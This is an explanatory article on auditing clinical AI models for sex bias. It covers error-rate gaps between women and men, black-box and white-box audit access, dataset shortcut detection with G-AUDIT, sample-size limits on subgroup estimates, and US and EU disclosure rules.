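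An audit of liver-disease models found a similar pattern. Researchers rebuilt four kinds of model from the records of 583 patients in India, 142 of them women, and all four missed a larger share of the women with liver disease than of the men. The difference was 21 percentage points for random forests and 24 for logistic regression, whose formula is readable. In a simulated audit, *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) also found a larger gender bias in a logistic regression than in a random forest. A model with a readable formula may still be unfair, and comparing its error rates for women and men is a direct way to check.

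Few developers or researchers publish separate results for women and men. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies of commercial radiology products. Among studies of products for both sexes, 366 recorded how many patients were women and men, but only 59 of these gave results for each. Recent studies were no more likely than older ones to report results for subgroups, and manufacturer funding made no clear difference. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product in Japan with reported performance by sex.

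### From a gap to its cause

Straw and colleagues list several possible reasons for the gaps they found. The training data contained fewer women, and the usual measurements may work less well for them. For example, the standard criteria for troponin, a blood test, miss one in five heart attacks in women. Or the disease may be harder to predict in women, in which case no model could close the gap. The researchers say their evaluation can't distinguish between some of these causes.

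Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a black-box audit, in which the auditor can only choose inputs and see outputs, can establish that a problem exists but offers little help in diagnosing or fixing it. A model can also pass a simple test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, especially if the developer knows the test in advance and adjusts the outputs to pass it.

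Black-box tests can still narrow down the causes. Suppose a model misses more heart attacks in women, either because it lowers the risk score when the recorded sex is female or because it relies on troponin. A swap test can distinguish these causes, since changing the recorded sex alters the output only in the first case. If the model has no sex field, the auditor can change the troponin result instead. Testing inputs this way becomes impractical when a model has thousands of them and the auditor doesn't know which to try.

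Casper and colleagues recommend two further kinds of access. White-box access includes the model's weights and activations, which auditors need for probes and activation patching. Outside-the-box access includes training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Outside-the-box access requires no interpretability method, but it may be more useful for finding a hidden sex correction. Unlike the model's weights, documentation can identify an input as an eGFR from the 2021 equation, which adjusts for sex.

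White-box access also lets auditors probe a model's internal representations. Casper and colleagues point out that when a probe fails to find a feature there, this gives stronger assurance than any set of test cases, since no finite number of cases can guarantee how a model will treat the next patient. However, probes for sex rarely fail on chest X-rays.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on black-box tests and consider them the minimum access any auditor should have. The results indisputably come from the system being tested, whereas evidence about code or training data leaves room to argue about what the finished system does. The tests also don't expose trade secrets, and an auditor can repeat them after every update. But they agree that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, because it doesn't show what developers intended or whether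 they followed good practice, and it may not provide the evidence a harmed patient needs to seek redress.

Developers often object that wider access would leak their technology. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely, without copying the model, or work in a secure room at the company. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors would add legal protection. Patient privacy is another reason for a hospital's auditor to use these arrangements.

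### Auditing the data before training

An audit can begin before a model exists. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed G-AUDIT, which searches a dataset for attributes a future model could use as shortcuts. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives the example of rulers, which often appear in photographs from a cancer clinic because doctors track the growth of tumours. A model trained on these photographs can learn to associate rulers with cancer.

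Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, score each attribute in two ways. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*A*)

*Y* is the diagnosis, *A* is the attribute, and *H* is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier to define proxies. Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the data the future model will receive, such as images or text. When the disease affects the data, as it does in an image, the researchers train a separate network for each diagnosis so that the attribute doesn't appear detectable only because the disease is detectable. An attribute that scores high on both measures is a possible shortcut. A specialist then has to decide whether it is a flaw in the data or a legitimate sign of disease.

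The first test used 25,331 images of skin lesions, some cancerous.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. Sex scored low on both measures, so an auditor with limited time should check the cameras first. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, varied how strongly it correlated with the diagnosis, and reversed the correlation in the test set. In this worst case, AUROC fell by about 0.2 for marks as informative as the flagged attributes.

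Sex can have a low utility score and still help a model predict a diagnosis. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have a disease, and there are equal numbers of each. Uncertainty about the diagnosis is 0.72 bits, and learning a patient's sex reduces it by only 0.05 bits, but a model that used nothing but sex would reach an AUROC of 0.66. Drenkow and colleagues adjust the raw reduction for chance and for the number of categories, so their scores aren't in bits. Utility is also calculated for one attribute at a time, so it can miss a use of sex that depends on the patient's age.

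The second test shows that an attribute ranked above sex can be a proxy for it. Drenkow and colleagues examined 5,201 passages from medical notes that might contain stigmatising language about patients. For two of three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's sex, which suggests that a model would more readily learn to recognise the specialty. But one of the specialties was obstetrics and gynaecology, where every patient was female. A model that relied on that specialty would treat a group of women differently without detecting anyone's sex directly. The researchers acknowledge that their ranking doesn't rule out differences in performance between groups.

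A dataset audit identifies information a model could exploit, but a particular model may not use it. The audit also depends on the diagnoses being correct. If doctors overlooked heart disease in women, the labels would contain the same mistakes, and neither score would reveal them. Error rates calculated from those labels would also be wrong.

### Small groups and unclear labels

An overall result puts surprisingly loose limits on the result for women. Walston and colleagues derive the worst case with a short formula:

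lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / subgroup's share

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model detects. For one widely studied chest X-ray product, it averaged 84%, and 47% of the patients were women. If women were also 47% of the ill patients, and all the missed patients were women, sensitivity for women would be 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. If women were only 35% of the ill patients, it could be as low as 54%.

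Testing women and men separately removes this uncertainty only if there are enough of each. Walston and colleagues calculate that measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 139 women and 139 men with tuberculosis. If 10% of the people tested have the disease, that requires testing about 2,800 people. Of 21 tuberculosis datasets, 14 may have been too small. Even with that many patients, the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity between the sexes would be about 7 points.

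*Sex bias consideration in healthcare machine-learning research* (Talwar, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 papers on models for rheumatoid arthritis and found only three that broke down their results by sex. One of the three reported how many of its model's correct and incorrect results were for men. Its figures imply that the model missed 6 of 78 men with the disease (8%) and 3 of 19 women (16%). With only 19 women, their true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 38%, so the difference may be due to chance.

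Large studies have the same problem when they divide patients into smaller subgroups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* included 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers, which limited the accuracy of the sensitivity estimates for those subgroups.

Small samples also affect who wins a dispute. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If an auditor must presume that a model treats women and men equally until the data prove otherwise, a developer who tests few women will rarely lose. Requiring the developer to prove that any gap is below a stated limit would instead give them a reason to test more women.

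All these methods need a sex label for each patient, so any ambiguity in the label makes their results ambiguous too. Talwar and colleagues had to assume that "sex" meant biological sex, or that every participant was cisgender, because none of the 52 papers made it clear. Straw and colleagues write that confusing sex with gender often makes it impossible to break down a model's performance by either. Drenkow and colleagues call the same attribute in the medical notes "gender" in one passage and "sex" in another, and G-AUDIT would produce the same scores under either name.

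Error rates, like attributions, can hide mistakes about transgender patients. If transgender patients made up 1% of the ill patients marked F and a model missed them all, the group's detection rate would fall only from 90% to 89.1%. A dataset audit may also remove these patients, even where the record identifies them. In their third test, which used intensive-care records, Drenkow and colleagues merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 members.

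### What developers must disclose

Regulatory approval doesn't show that a product works for both sexes. Walston and colleagues note that FDA authorisation or the European CE mark indicates that a product performs its intended task, not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups.

In the United States, the 2024 text of 45 CFR 92.210 bars hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that "measure" sex, among other traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule doesn't require them to publish what they find.

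The duty to identify tools applies most clearly to those that use sex directly. Height is associated with sex but isn't ordinarily a measure of it, so a hospital's search could miss a model that used height as a proxy, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. Values derived from sex fall in between. The kidney equation takes sex as an input, so a hospital should identify the equation itself. But a second model that receives only the resulting eGFR has no input labelled "sex", and a hospital that checked only the list of inputs would miss the connection.

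Another US rule applies to companies that sell certified record systems. The 2024 version required them to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including whether sex is an input, how well the training data represent different groups and how the developer checked for fairness. It didn't specifically require them to trace sex through proxies or laboratory formulas. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements too. The final rule kept most of the proposal's core objectives, so vendors may no longer have to provide this information.

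The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a broader approach. It classes AI as high-risk when it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to consider where the data came from. These requirements can cover proxies, derived values and who filled in the sex field, though the Act names none of them. Article 13 requires instructions for users that describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The 2024 text applies these rules to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.
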